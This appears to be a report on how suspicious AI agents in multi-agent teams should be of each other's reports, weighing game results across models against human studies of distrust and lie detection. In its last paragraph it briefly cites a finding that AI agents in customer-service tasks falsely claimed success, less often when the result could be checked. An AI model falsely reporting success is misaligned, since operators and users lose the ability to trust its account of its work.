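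GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every condition, but which of the other models did best depended on how often D failed. With a perfect partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents averaged 3.79 coins per game and Sonnet's 3.08. When D failed in the first two games, Gemini's average fell to 1.92 and Sonnet's to 2.71. A builder choosing between these two might therefore prefer Gemini if they expect few failures and Sonnet if they expect many.

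### Whether suspicion improves judgment

Suspicion might be worth its drawbacks if it made a receiver better at recognizing false reports, but whether it does so in people is disputed. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020), 93 students watched videos of people who denied stealing $100, half of whom were lying. Some students squinted, which a small pilot study had found to make people less trusting, and others opened their eyes wide. On a seven-point scale of deceptiveness, the squinters rated honest people as more deceptive than liars (4.15 versus 3.27), while the wide-eyed students rated liars as more deceptive than honest people (4.22 versus 3.27).

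In a second study, 54 students each watched one silent video. The squinters again rated honest people as more deceptive than liars (5.31 to 3.19), while a group given no instructions about their eyes rated the two about equally. When the squinters judged honest people, they mentioned more false signs of lying, such as looking away. Stel and colleagues conclude that distrust makes people think more deliberately and so rely more on mistaken beliefs about liars, which partly explains their errors.

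In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) agrees that distrust makes people misjudge honest speakers, but rejects the idea that relying on false cues such as looking away explains accuracy far below chance. Looking away is useless as a sign of lying, so relying on it should only reduce accuracy to chance. To do much worse, people would need to rely on a cue that is much more common in honest speakers than in liars, or to judge an unusual set of speakers, such as awkward truth-tellers and smooth liars. Levine reads earlier research as showing that suspicion makes people worse at recognizing truths and better at recognizing lies, with little effect on overall accuracy.

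In their reply, *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) distinguish distrust, which is expecting bad motives, from suspicion, which is being unsure about motives. They argue that research on suspicion therefore can't refute their result. They add that one of the false signs does point the wrong way, because people associate lying with more hand movements, when liars make fewer. But only 27.8% of participants mentioned hand movements, which seems too few to explain a gap of more than two points. Levine's objection to the mechanism is the stronger argument. Two small studies with few speakers also can't establish that distrust generally pushes accuracy below chance.

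Even if Levine is right that suspicion helps people spot lies as much as it hurts their accuracy on truths, the two effects cancel out only when half of the messages are lies. If suspicion lowered people's accuracy on truths from 61% to 51% and raised their accuracy on lies from 47% to 57%, they would still be right 54% of the time with equal numbers of each. If 90% of messages were true, their accuracy would fall from 60% to 52%. Levine recommends being suspicious selectively, where deception is common or especially harmful, and judging what people say against context and evidence.

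Being generally distrustful may not even make people believe less. In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025) measured how trusting 679 people were and later asked them to judge whether ambiguous statements were true. Across three studies, the statements appeared without a source, as other participants' claims, or as courtroom testimony. More trusting people expected others to lie less, but neither their trust nor that expectation predicted how many statements they judged true. The studies measured how readily people believed statements, not how accurately they judged them. Bertram and colleagues cite a 2024 replication that found no link between general trust and accuracy, but did find that trusting people were readier to believe.

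The statements were deliberately hard to judge and the participants had no track records to use, so the result doesn't show that trust in a particular reporter is irrelevant. It is still another reason for a builder to measure how an agent treats reports instead of relying on a description of the agent as "skeptical".

### Other costs of suspicion

Excess suspicion leads to duplicated work, including among AI agents. In Chen's game, Flash paid for 5.69 checks per game even when D was always right. Chen also warns that one unreliable agent can lead to more checking of agents that never failed, and suggests that operators monitor who checks whom. Otherwise, a burst of failures from one bad update could leave a team checking too much long after the problem was fixed.

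There is also evidence that suspicious agents discard good information. In Basta and colleagues' experiment, an instruction meant to stop GPT-6 Luna from giving in to users who were wrong also roughly halved how often it accepted correct challenges from users who claimed expertise.

Suspicion may also lead others to ignore an agent's warnings. Suppose the coordinator believes only 20% of what an agent reports, and the agent warns that a release will delete customer records. If checking takes 2 hours and would avoid a loss of 50 hours, it is worthwhile whenever the warning has more than a 4% chance of being true, and 20% is well above that. An agent can therefore be far too unreliable for the coordinator to merge its fixes while its warnings are still worth checking. Direct evidence about ignored warnings among AI agents is lacking. The closest evidence is the rejected corrections in Basta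 and colleagues' experiment, since each was a warning that the model had made a mistake.

People who feel distrusted may also do less. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006), one person could set a minimum level of performance before another chose how much to do. Most people in the second role did less when the first person set a minimum, and most who reacted badly took it as a sign of distrust. An earlier version, *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), reports that most people in the first role trusted the other person and set no minimum, and that they got better performance on average than those who set one. Later replications largely confirmed that control can make people do less, but found that this loss was usually too small to cancel out the benefits of control.

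There is no comparable evidence that AI agents put in less effort when another agent checks them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which models how long-lived personal agents respond to incentives, treats the strength of checking as fixed and leaves out the agent's strategic response to it. Advani found that agents in customer-service tasks falsely claimed success less often where a simulated customer could check the result, which hints at the opposite. The human experiment also imposed a minimum in advance, which is different from testing a fix after the agent has finished. An agent that doesn't know about a check can't respond to it. To find out whether announced checks affect the work, the builder can have the coordinator announce them on a random half of jobs and compare the quality of the fixes.
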